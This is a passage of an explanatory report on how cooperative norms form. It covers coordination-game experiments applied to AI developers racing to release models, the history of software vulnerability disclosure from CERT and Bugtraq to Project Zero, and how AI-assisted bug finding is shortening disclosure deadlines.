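| 2 for six periods, then 14 | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, then 14 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

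The middle row most closely resembles rehearsing on harmless models and then meeting a dangerous one. About 70% of those groups succeeded while the stake was 2. When it jumped to 14, more than half of the successful groups failed, and the groups did not do significantly better than those that had faced 14 from the start. This null result is discouraging for the rehearsal argument. Groups whose stake rose gradually did better, but their lead over the groups that faced a jump just missed the usual threshold for significance in the last six periods (p = 0.06).

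When the stakes jumped, the share of players who gave fell by only about 15 percentage points. But one player holding back was enough to make a group fail, so a few nervous players caused most of the harm. Groups that failed rarely recovered.

The economists then shuffled everyone into new groups, with the stake at its highest level. At first, 86% of the players from gradual groups gave, against 74% of the others, but the difference disappeared by the next period. Players from the gradual groups apparently arrived with some optimism and lost it when their new partners let them down, so they seem to have learned an expectation about other people more than a habit.

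Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, varied group size instead. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's pay depended partly on the lowest number picked. If all chose 7, each earned 90 cents. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents, while a player who chose 1 always earned 30 cents. In all five groups that began with 12 people, the lowest choice fell to 1.

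Weber then started with pairs and slowly added people, usually one at a time, up to 12. In nine of these groups, newcomers could see what had happened before they joined. Five of the nine kept the lowest choice at 3 or more for at least two periods at full size, including three that kept it at 7. In three other groups, newcomers knew nothing of the past, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1 in all three by the time they had eight members. The samples are small, and the difference has only weak statistical support when each group is counted once. Still, it suggests that laboratories founded after a norm has formed need to know how the earlier ones behaved, and to know that everyone else knows it too.

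In one of Weber's groups, the lowest number chosen tended to fall by one whenever a new member joined. Players came to expect the fall and lowered their own choices in advance. Developers could similarly come to expect each new competitor to loosen a rule a little.

Most related experiments support the same conclusion. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let players leave groups and let groups merge, and most communities ended up with large groups that cooperated well. Julian Romero found in 2015 that groups coordinate better when the cost of effort has risen to a given level than when it has fallen to that level, even though the final payoffs are identical. However, when Theo Offerman and Ailko van der Veen used subsidies to revive failed cooperation in a 2013 study, a large, sudden subsidy worked better than a gradual one.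 None of these experiments repeated the Beijing design.

In both the Beijing game and Weber's, a player who is sure the others will cooperate does best by cooperating too, so T is no greater than R and the left side of the inequality is never positive. These experiments show how people get over their fear that others will drop out, but they don't test what happens when dropping out is profitable.

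### Experiments where cheating pays

*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) reports an experiment in which players were tempted to defect. At the University of Wisconsin, 110 students played a two-round prisoner's dilemma with each of 20 partners in turn. In each round, a player could take some points or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake over the two rounds was fixed, but the amount in each round varied.

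| Share of the stakes in round two | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 60% | 55% | 16% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |

When most of the money was in the second round, players were very cooperative in the first round and almost entirely selfish in the second. Some presumably cooperated at first so that they could exploit their partner's trust later. Among pairs with something at stake in both rounds, 232 began with both players cooperating, and only 26 finished that way. Starting small still had some value, since pairs earned the most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. Above that ratio, pairs lost more from betrayals than they gained from the extra trust.

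The players knew that the second round was the last, which makes this a severe test. It corresponds to an AI contest only if developers think they know when the contest will end. *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) reports a more hopeful result from a game in which players chose how much to contribute to a common good. Cooperation was higher in groups that added members slowly than in groups that grew fast, and both old and new members of the slow-growing groups were better off.

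It may also matter who sets the pace. In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2019), players proposed how to split the stakes between two rounds, and the computer picked one proposal from each pair. The share of players who usually saved more for the second round rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. Over the last ten games, these pairs earned about 10% more than pairs whose split was drawn at random. Where the split was fairly even, they earned about 19% more than pairs given the same splits. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that players read a partner's proposal as a sign of character. If so, a laboratory that volunteers for a gradual release would earn more trust than one slowed by a regulator or a shortage of computing power.

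### Where AI developers fit and where they don't

The Beijing game resembles the GPT-2 case in that withholding a model protects people only while everyone who has a similar one withholds it. In 2019, two graduate students ended that protection by releasing their own version. The prisoner's dilemma represents the commercial temptation that was mostly missing in 2019. A contest between AI companies probably combines the two, with some developers rushing for profit and others because they expect a rival to rush first.

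No AI developer controls how much the stakes rise at each step. The partners in Watson's model agree on their stakes, and experimenters can raise stakes two points at a time. But a developer may not know how capable its next model is until it has trained it, and it cannot stop a competitor from making a much bigger jump. It can divide its own jump into smaller releases, but that helps less if its rivals don't do the same.

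Players in these experiments also find out at once whether everyone cooperated, whereas a company can cut a safety test short without telling anyone. The longer this goes unnoticed, the more the company can gain from it. With the payoffs used earlier and constant stakes, cooperation survives if a developer can rush unnoticed for six rounds before the other responds, but not for seven. Regular outside inspection could therefore do more to sustain a norm than a long history of good conduct.

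The payoffs also leave out effects on the public. In the model, one developer punishes another for rushing a release by rushing its own, which would expose users and bystanders to even more systems that are poorly tested. A company might reasonably hesitate to carry out this threat, and the threat won't deter a competitor that doesn't believe it. Criticism, lost customers or legal penalties would be safer punishments, provided they were severe enough.

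Finally, the models treat the future stakes as known, while real developers have to guess them. A company that believes the next model will permanently decide the contest sees no later rounds worth protecting, so it has the same reason to rush whether or not its belief is correct.

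## How did researchers and software vendors come to agree on disclosure?

The first organised practice for handling software security flaws was to report them privately and say nothing in public until the vendor had a fix. This practice lasted about 12 years. It grew out of an emergency on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between internet computers through flaws in common Unix software. The program, later called the Morris worm, disabled perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

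An informal network of users and administrators brought the worm under control. DARPA (1988), the American military's research agency, announced a more permanent arrangement on 13 December, a Computer Emergency Response Team with a coordination centre (CERT/CC, or just CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Response Teams*, CERT was supposed to help people communicate during emergencies, and only later began talking to vendors about flaws.

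People who found a flaw could report it to CERT, which would contact the vendor and warn the public once a fix existed. Luening (2000) noted in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* that CERT said nothing if the vendor never produced a fix. A vendor could therefore ignore a report with almost no consequence. In terms of the earlier inequality, an unfixed flaw might do a lot of harm (H), but the vendor bore only a small share of it (s), because customers who had never heard of the flaw could not complain about it. Fixing the flaw also took engineers away from other work.

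### Bugtraq and the case for publishing everything

In November 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list for discussing flaws in detail. Its members often published exploits, programs that show how to attack a flaw. Supporters of full disclosure argued that administrators could protect themselves only from dangers they knew about, and that vendors fixed flaws faster when embarrassed by them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalled in Crypto-Gram's *Full Disclosure* (2001) that under the old system vendors had left flaws unfixed for years and sometimes threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

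Jennifer Myers used the list this way on 5 February 1996 to describe a flaw in phf, a directory program that came with popular web servers. The flaw let outsiders run commands on the server. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) reports that within weeks IBM, CERT and CERT's Australian counterpart had all published instructions for correcting it. Nobody can know how long a private report would have taken, but few vendors had ever responded to one that quickly.

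Publishing exploits was the most disputed part of disclosure. In *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000), Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, said that some vendors ignored a flaw until they saw a working attack on it. The L0pht, a hacker group, mocked this attitude on its website by quoting Microsoft's dismissal of a flaw as "entirely theoretical" and describing its own work as "making the theoretical practical since 1992". But Marcus Ranum, who had founded an intrusion-detection software company, thought the published tools were creating "armies of script kiddies", meaning attackers who run other people's programs without understanding them.

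### Two compromises in 2000

By 2000 some people who found security flaws were giving vendors a day's notice or less. A researcher who called himself rain forest puppy grew tired of vendors' complaints. When he posted his *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) to Bugtraq that June, he said vendors kept telling him that they "were never given a chance", or that an unwritten standard called for some number of days' warning. These complaints suggest that a norm of warning the vendor already existed, although nobody had settled how much warning was enough. He wrote down how much he would give, promised to follow his own policy and said everyone else could do as they liked.

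In October, rain forest puppy revised the policy to be, in his words, "less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication". *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* gave a vendor five days to reply and required it to stay in touch at least every five days after that. A vendor could take longer over the patch if it kept talking to the finder, but if it went quiet, it could expect the finder to publish.

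CERT changed its own rule in the same month. Hernan (2000) announced the *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* in a message to Bugtraq, a mailing list that had grown up in opposition to CERT's secrecy. From 9 October, CERT would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing an established technical standard. Government Technology reported that CERT still would not publish exploits because, in its experience, they harmed many more people than they helped.

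Levy called the new policy a step in the right direction. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that attackers didn't need 45 days. CERT's current policy still sets 45 days. In it, CERT explains that it doesn't keep unfixed flaws secret because, without a responsible way to get a flaw published, people who find one "often feel they have no choice" but to publish it themselves to force the vendor to act.

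By the standard set out earlier, CERT's practice adapted, because CERT kept its aim of protecting users and the private first report but openly replaced the rule that had let vendors wait indefinitely. Levy thought full disclosure had moved over ten years from an extreme view to the accepted one. Shawn Hernan, who led CERT's vulnerability team, thought people were moving towards the middle. Hernan's description fits the policy better, since 45 days of secrecy was much longer than Bugtraq's more impatient members would wait.

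### Scott Culp and the worms of 2001

Worms soon did far more damage than Morris's had. On 19 July 2001 a version of Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. That October, in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, put much of the blame on people who published exploits. He named five worms from the past year: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Someone had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws that each one attacked, and in some cases the worm's author had copied the published code and even its file names.

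Culp also answered the usual arguments for publishing exploits. He argued that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He added that exploits had not frightened users into protecting themselves, since few had installed the patches that were available long before the worms, sometimes a year before. He warned that if openness about flaws kept leading to attacks, vendors would look for other ways to protect their customers.

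He wanted anyone who found a flaw to tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then publish enough for users to protect themselves, rather than return to the practice of 1988. He said most of the security community already worked this way.

The copied file names are good evidence that published exploits helped the people who wrote the worms. It is harder to tell how many of the worms would have appeared without them. A skilled attacker can often work out a flaw from its patch, as the gang did in the WardList example, and Culp himself said that most users had left their machines unpatched. Code Red is also awkward for him because the security company eEye had reported that flaw to Microsoft and waited for the patch before publishing its account in June. The usual form of coordinated disclosure had therefore not prevented the worm, and Culp could object only to how much detail eEye had published.

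The Register, which was openly hostile to the essay, reported in *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) that large companies and security vendors liked it and nearly everyone else disliked it. In November, Microsoft proposed an industry standard for reporting and handling flaws, which drew both criticism and praise, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Grand Security Plan* (2001).

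### The standard that failed

In February 2002, two researchers tried to write a standard in a more open forum by submitting a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue. Chris Wysopal had belonged to the L0pht and by then worked at @stake, a security company that had absorbed it.

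Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, gave duties to both the software vendor and the finder of a flaw. The vendor had to acknowledge a report within 7 days. It was supposed to send an update every 7 days and try to fix the flaw within 30 days. If it could not, it had to give specific reasons. The finder was supposed to give more time to a vendor acting in good faith. If the vendor missed the agreed time, the finder could announce the flaw with help from a coordinator such as CERT. After releasing a fix, the vendor could ask for up to 30 more days before anyone published details useful to attackers. The vendor also had to credit any finder who had followed the process.

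The authors withdrew the draft on 18 March, about a month after submitting it. The immediate reason was that many members of the IETF's security advisory group doubted that a body for technical protocols should regulate how people behave, and Christey saw no way to reach consensus on that point. Reviewers also disagreed about the content. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant who had once given Microsoft 24 hours' notice of a flaw, objected that vendors would use the standard to call finders "irresponsible" and distract people from their own bad software, as McWilliams (2002) reported in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*.

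That December, Christey told an IETF mailing list that ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments. Even the most basic term, 30 days' notice before publication, was controversial, because some researchers and administrators wanted less and some vendors wanted more. He could not find another organisation with the IETF's international reach and open process that dealt with human practices.

The draft's failure left the Organization for Internet Safety, a group of software vendors and security companies that included Microsoft and @stake, to write disclosure guidelines. Christey had already noted that the group offered no open discussion. The guidelines it published in July 2003 were close to the failed draft.

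| Policy | Vendor's first reply | Time allowed for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0, October 2000 | 5 days | Flexible while the vendor stays in touch |
| CERT, October 2000 | No set time | 45 days, with exceptions |
| Christey and Wysopal, February 2002 | 7 days | 30 days, longer for vendors acting in good faith |
| Organization for Internet Safety, July 2003 | 7 days | 30 days as a starting point |

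All four policies had the finder contact the vendor before publishing. They differed on how long the finder should wait and, above all, on who could decide when the wait ended.

Disputes between researchers and vendors continued after the guidelines. In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, planned to show a conference in Las Vegas how attackers could take over Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Cisco had already patched the flaw he meant to use. Cisco and Lynn's employer, a member of the Organization for Internet Safety, had the slides torn out of the conference book. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The two companies then obtained a court order barring further discussion, but copies of the slides were soon circulating online.

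### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

On 5 June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the help system of Windows XP. Five days later he published it with a working exploit. He said he had spent those days trying to get Microsoft to agree to a fix within 60 days. Criminals were using the flaw within a week. Microsoft released a patch on 13 July, 38 days after his report.

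Both sides could cite the case in their favor. Ormandy's publication exposed users to attacks for about a month. But he said Microsoft would not promise a fix within 60 days, and it produced one well within that time.

On 20 July Ormandy and others on Google's security staff wrote that vendors were using the phrase "responsible disclosure" to leave flaws unfixed for months or years while calling anyone who published irresponsible. They proposed a 60-day limit for serious flaws in widely used software. Two days later Microsoft announced that it would now say "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", explaining that arguments about the word "responsible" were getting in the way of protecting users.

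Guninski had made nearly the same complaint about the label eight years earlier, with only his own reputation behind him, and it carried more weight coming from Google. Microsoft changed its vocabulary much more than its terms. It still wanted people who found flaws to wait for a patch before publishing them, and it did not accept a fixed deadline, though it allowed for earlier warnings if attacks had begun. Other organisations set deadlines anyway. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, adopted a 180-day deadline in August 2010, and Google's Project Zero later chose 90 days.

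### Does publicity speed up patches?

The argument for full disclosure depends on vendors responding to pressure. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested whether they do, using records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated the chance that a vendor that had not yet released a patch would release one at any given moment, before and after the flaw became public. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times.

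As a hypothetical example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, half of all flaws will still lack one after 69 days. If the chance rises to 2.5%, half will still lack one after about 27 days.

Publication may not have caused the whole difference, because finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish. Some may publish when they know a patch is nearly ready, which would exaggerate the effect, while others publish because a vendor is unusually slow, which would hide some of it. The study also found that vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not disclosed. That might reflect CERT's deadline and its standing with vendors. But CERT declines some reports based on their scope and severity, so the flaws it handles may differ from the rest. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of publishing a flaw than for the effect of threatening to publish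 it.

Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that a software company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products, and by more if no patch was available. In the inequality, publicity raises s, the share of the harm that the vendor pays for.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled how a body like CERT should set its disclosure policy. In their model, a planner decides how long to protect the vendor from disclosure, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Without the threat of disclosure, the vendor patches later than is best for society because its customers bear part of the losses. Publishing the vulnerability immediately would leave users exposed while the vendor works on a patch. The best policy in the model is therefore a limited period of protection, short enough to make the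 vendor patch sooner. This supports having a deadline, but judging whether 45 days is the right one would require good estimates of the harm from attacks.

### What attackers do after disclosure

Arbaugh and colleagues studied CERT's records of break-ins from 1996 to 1999 for three heavily exploited flaws. For one of them, phf, break-ins stayed rare for months after Myers's message. In June 1996 someone wrote a program that automated the attack. Break-ins rose sharply from August and continued until November 1998. All three flaws had a fix before anyone automated the attack.

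This supports Culp's argument about exploits, since the great majority of phf break-ins came after the automated version appeared. It also suggests that waiting for a patch protects fewer people than one might hope, because many never install it. But the study covered the three flaws with the most incidents, and many victims never report a break-in, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary flaws.

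Fourteen honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attackers, recorded attacks in several periods between November 2002 and December 2003. After a flaw became public, attacks on each machine rose by 0.74 a day in a simple comparison, but by only 0.11 in a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws. The two methods also gave conflicting results on whether a patch for a known flaw then reduced attacks. Patches seem to have helped attackers start sooner, as the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a flaw was published with a patch and 40 days when there was no patch. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked at all, so these averages are based on few cases.

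Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used a much larger set of records: 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws whose finders had told vendors first. Under full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more firms, especially when many other flaws were appearing and security staff were busy. But the attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. In LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham took the earlier end as a sign that defenders had reacted faster, and they declined to conclude that limited disclosure was better.

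The same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage, because an attack in the first week, when no patch exists, is more likely to succeed than one a year later. Full disclosure may therefore do more harm in a given case even if it makes vendors more careful in general, an effect the study could not measure.

### Which parts survived, and why

Through every dispute from 1988 to 2010, finders were still expected to tell the vendor first. They were no longer generally expected to keep quiet for as long as the vendor liked, though Microsoft still asked for something close to that. Full disclosure was no longer seen as the normal first step, but it helped establish the finder's right to publish eventually, and CERT turned that right into a deadline. Most people accepted that finders deserved credit. How much technical detail to publish remained a matter of taste, and attempts to write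 one standard for everybody failed.

Precedent does not explain the agreement well. Private reporting had an official sponsor and a 12-year history, yet CERT itself abandoned the old version of it. Precedent had more influence on the time limits, which people seem reluctant to reargue once they have workable ones. The 7- and 30-day limits in Christey and Wysopal's draft reappeared in the industry guidelines a year later, and CERT has kept its 45-day limit since 2000.

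Damage from attacks explains why CERT exists, and the worms of 2001 clearly prompted Culp's essay. But rain forest puppy and CERT had both published their compromises in 2000. Costly attacks had happened by then too, such as the ILOVEYOU worm that May, but rain forest puppy said he was responding to vendors' complaints, and CERT said it was balancing the public's need to know against the vendors' need for time. Culp blamed the damage of 2001 on the exploits and his critics blamed it on the software, so each side gained a new argument for what it already believed.

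Bargaining power best explains the record. Finders could publish whenever they liked, and vendors had no reliable way to stop them, as Cisco discovered. But usually only the vendor could produce the patch, so a finder who cared about users had reason to wait. Vendors therefore gave up indefinite silence, and finders came to accept a delay. No one has directly tested this explanation against the others, and conscience may also have played a part, since many finders waited when they could have become famous sooner by publishing. If bargaining power is the right explanation, the agreement depended on finders staying free to publish, and a vendor could weaken it by paying them to give up that freedom.

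## Did the 90-day disclosure deadline survive AI-driven bug finding?

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team it paid to look for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team needed neither money nor goodwill from other vendors, and it gave every vendor the same 90-day disclosure deadline.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors set the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws (Project Zero, 2019). Under the new rule, Project Zero also published the details of a flaw if the vendor replied that it would not fix it.

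### The dispute with Microsoft

On 11 January 2015 Google published details of flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft planned to fix them. Chris Betz of Microsoft's security response centre complained that this felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", as eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) answered that Microsoft had forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier, when security companies depended on it for business and technical help, whereas Google depended on it for neither.

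Waiting two more days would probably have done users more good than harm. But if Google had waited as a favour to Microsoft, other vendors could have asked for favours too. In February, Google instead relaxed the rule for every vendor. If a vendor named a release date for its patch within 14 days after the deadline, Google would wait until that date, and deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or American holidays.

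Google (2015) extended the 90-day rule to all its researchers and invited others to copy the text word for word. It called the figure "middle-of-the-road". Yahoo also allowed 90 days, while CERT allowed 45 and the Zero Day Initiative 120. The security firm modzero later adopted a policy with much of Google's wording, and Anthropic set a 90-day deadline when it started reporting flaws.

Google reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days. Among the 73 flaws that Google had reported and vendors had fixed since October 2014, the share fixed within 90 days was 95%. The second figure favors vendors because it excludes any flaw reported in October and still unfixed in February.

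### Revisions from 2020 to 2025

Project Zero had been free to publish as soon as a vendor released a fix. Some vendors found it hard to predict when the team would consider a flaw fixed, and others wanted more time for users to install the patch. In 2020 the team tried holding all details until day 90, even if the fix came on day 20. Willis (2020), who announced the trial, hoped that vendors who wanted more time for installation would finish their patches sooner. He also hoped they would use the time to repair underlying causes, since attackers could often get around a superficial fix with minor changes.

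Vendors did not become significantly faster at writing patches, so Willis (2021) gave them 90 days to write one and, if they met that deadline, gave users another 30 days to install it before the details came out. He called this "90+30" policy a slight regression in how quickly details became public, and said the team intended to shorten both periods gradually. He thought moving immediately to 60+30 would be too abrupt, but that 84+28 was likely for 2022. Instead, 90+30 stayed in force until November 2026.

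In 2025 Project Zero turned to products built from other companies' parts, where a chip maker may fix a driver months before a phone maker passes the fix on to users. Willis (2025) announced that the team would start publicly naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting each flaw, without giving technical details. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists, for example, three reports that Apple received on 30 October 2026, all with deadlines of 28 January 2027.

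By July 2025, Project Zero had handled 1,927 flaws since introducing its two-week grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the grace period, and Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. It counts 96.9% of the flaws as fixed in time, but about one fix in eight needed the grace period.

It is harder to say how much of this the deadline caused. Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But it has no comparison group and acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without deadlines. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors handling other finders' reports more slowly.

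### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and ARM about Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that let a malicious program read data it should not see. The flaws affected most of the world's computers. Chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies all had to work on protecting them, which took more than 90 days.

Google extended the deadline twice, the second time to 9 January 2018, according to Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs from Government Officials*. Outsiders then noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw. The companies disclosed Meltdown and Spectre on 3 January, 216 days after the first report.

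None of them had told CERT or its government counterpart, US-CERT, and both learned of the flaws that day. When a congressional committee asked why, the companies said they had followed standard industry practice, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Intel added that the risk to industrial control systems was probably low.

When far more was at stake than usual, Google kept the flaws secret past its 90-day deadline. That was defensible, because publishing on day 90 would have exposed nearly everyone to flaws they could not fix. But Google also had its own products and customers to protect, so it was extending a deadline that applied to itself. Waiting was also risky, because researchers at universities and other companies had found the same flaws independently.

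Project Zero counts this among its five exceptions, which together cover 10 of the 2,103 cases it had handled by July 2025. In 2020 it allowed about 100 days for three flaws that attackers were already using, although its usual limit for such flaws was seven days. So Project Zero kept to its deadlines in ordinary cases and relaxed them in a few where it expected early publication to do unusual harm.

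### What AI changed

Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, according to Silvanovich. Attackers can use language models too, so when one person finds a flaw with a model, someone else is more likely to find it before the vendor fixes it.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, wrote in April 2026 that different groups were reporting the same flaws within the few days it took to add a fix. Clemens Lang, an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, had also seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw during an embargo. These firsthand accounts cover only people who reported what they found, and nobody knows how many others found flaws and kept quiet.

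A simple model shows why the rate of rediscovery matters so much. Suppose other people find a flaw at random times, after an average wait of m days. The chance that at least one of them has found it by day T is

1 − e^(−T/m).

| Average wait for another finder | Found by day 7 | Found by day 30 | Found by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 100 days | 7% | 26% | 59% |
| 10 days | 50% | 95% | Almost 100% |

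The rediscovery times are hypothetical. Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 makes a large difference only in the middle row. A 90-day embargo is already fairly safe if rediscovery usually takes years, and a 30-day embargo fails nearly as often as a 90-day one if rediscovery takes about ten days.

The rate probably also varies with how many people are searching. Thousands of researchers may use a model to search the Linux kernel for bugs, while hardly anyone searches a program like WardList, the hospital software in the earlier example. Duplicate reports about Linux are therefore weak evidence of the rate for software that few people search.

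Language models also help attackers work out from a patch what flaw it fixes. Silvanovich suggests assuming that an exploit can follow a patch immediately, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model. If exploits can come that quickly, withholding details of the flaw for 30 days after a fix protects few users, and may make some people feel safe enough to delay updating.

The same change weakens Project Zero's older argument that publishing an unfixed flaw gave attackers little help because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skilled labour. If a model can do much of that labour, users are in more danger when a vendor misses the deadline. AI has made both long secrecy and early publication riskier, and only faster repair reduces both risks.

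### How the Dirty Frag embargo broke

At the end of April 2026, a Linux flaw called Copy Fail became public. It let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of the machine. The security company Theori had found the flaw with the help of its own AI tools.

On 29 and 30 April the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two related flaws, known as Dirty Frag, to the Linux kernel's maintainers. He also sent patches to the kernel's networking developers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). A fix for one flaw entered the kernel's public code on 5 May. On 7 May Kim sent the details to a private mailing list for distributions (the companies and projects that package Linux for users). Everyone on the list was supposed to keep the details secret until 12 May.

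The security developer Brad Spengler, who was not part of the embargo, had already remarked publicly that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. A programmer known as SiCk read the fix, worked out the flaw and published an exploit on 7 May. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), SiCk apologised to Kim but said that nobody had mentioned an embargo. SiCk told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*).

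With the distributions' agreement, Kim published everything that same day, including his own exploit, although one of the two flaws still had no patch. The distributions had expected five days to prepare and got none. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reported that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches and temporary protections by 8 May, while several other distributions were still working on theirs. Kim later wrote that the 5 May fix had accidentally introduced another flaw, which lasted about nine days. If he is right, fixing flaws quickly can create new ones.

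SiCk said no AI was involved in finding the flaw, so Dirty Frag is poor evidence that language models cause rediscovery. It is much better evidence that an embargo gives little protection once a fix is public, a problem Firefox already had in 2011. AI may have contributed indirectly, since Copy Fail had drawn attention to that part of the kernel. Sam James, a Linux developer, thought the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. A 30-day deadline would not have helped, because this embargo was supposed to last less than two weeks.

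### Project Zero's new schedule

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that it would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had released a fix. The deadline is 90 days for now. It falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Google's security staff had also proposed a 60-day limit in 2010.

The team also dropped the grace period and the 30 days for installing patches. It now reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one, and it wanted a rule that both it and vendors could automate. It will still track whether vendors have fixed a flaw, but a fix will not change the disclosure date.

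The WardList vendor released its fix on day 54. The table shows when details would have come out under each version of Project Zero's rule, both for that fix and for one released on day 100. Where a version included a grace period, the dates are for a vendor that asked for one.

| Rule | Fix on day 54 | Fix on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014: 90 days, or sooner if fixed | Day 54 at the earliest | Day 90 |
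| 2015: grace period added | Day 54 at the earliest | Day 100 at the earliest |
| 2020: full 90 days | Day 90 | Day 100 |
| 2021: 90+30 | Day 84 | Day 120 |
| November 2026: full 90, no grace period | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| February 2027: full 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| January 2028: full 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Under the 2028 rule, hospitals would run software with a published, unpatched flaw for 24 days, unless the vendor finished the patch sooner or found a temporary protection, such as switching off the faulty feature.

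When Project Zero consulted vendors, they objected that cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Some also worried that engineers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that vendors who could not meet the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the cuts. It still expects to make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, and it kept the seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already using.

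The phased schedule gives vendors about 14 months to move from a 90-day deadline to a 30-day one. It is hard to judge whether that is realistic, because the team's figures for July 2025 do not show how many fixes arrived within 30 days.

### Anthropic's overdue reports

Three days later Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, announced larger and faster cuts. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the 90-day limit with 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. After a patch appears, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

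Anthropic's reasons overlap with Project Zero's. It argues that the old norms assumed people would write fixes at human speed and that different people would rarely find the same flaw. It reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but gives no rate. It will negotiate longer periods when a fix is hard to install, as in critical infrastructure, or requires changing a technical standard. It also promises to include patches with its reports where possible and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports at once.

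The two companies disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that every flaw should get the same deadline, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives vendors less time for the worst flaws. A shorter deadline makes sense if it gets those flaws fixed sooner, since they put users at greater risk each day they go unfixed. But if the vendor misses the deadline anyway, the most dangerous flaws become public first.

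Anthropic also admitted that it had missed its old deadline for some high- and critical-severity flaws, which it had reported more than 90 days earlier and still had not disclosed. It gave the maintainers 30 more days and did not say how many flaws there were or why it had waited. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that these flaws had already gone undisclosed past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

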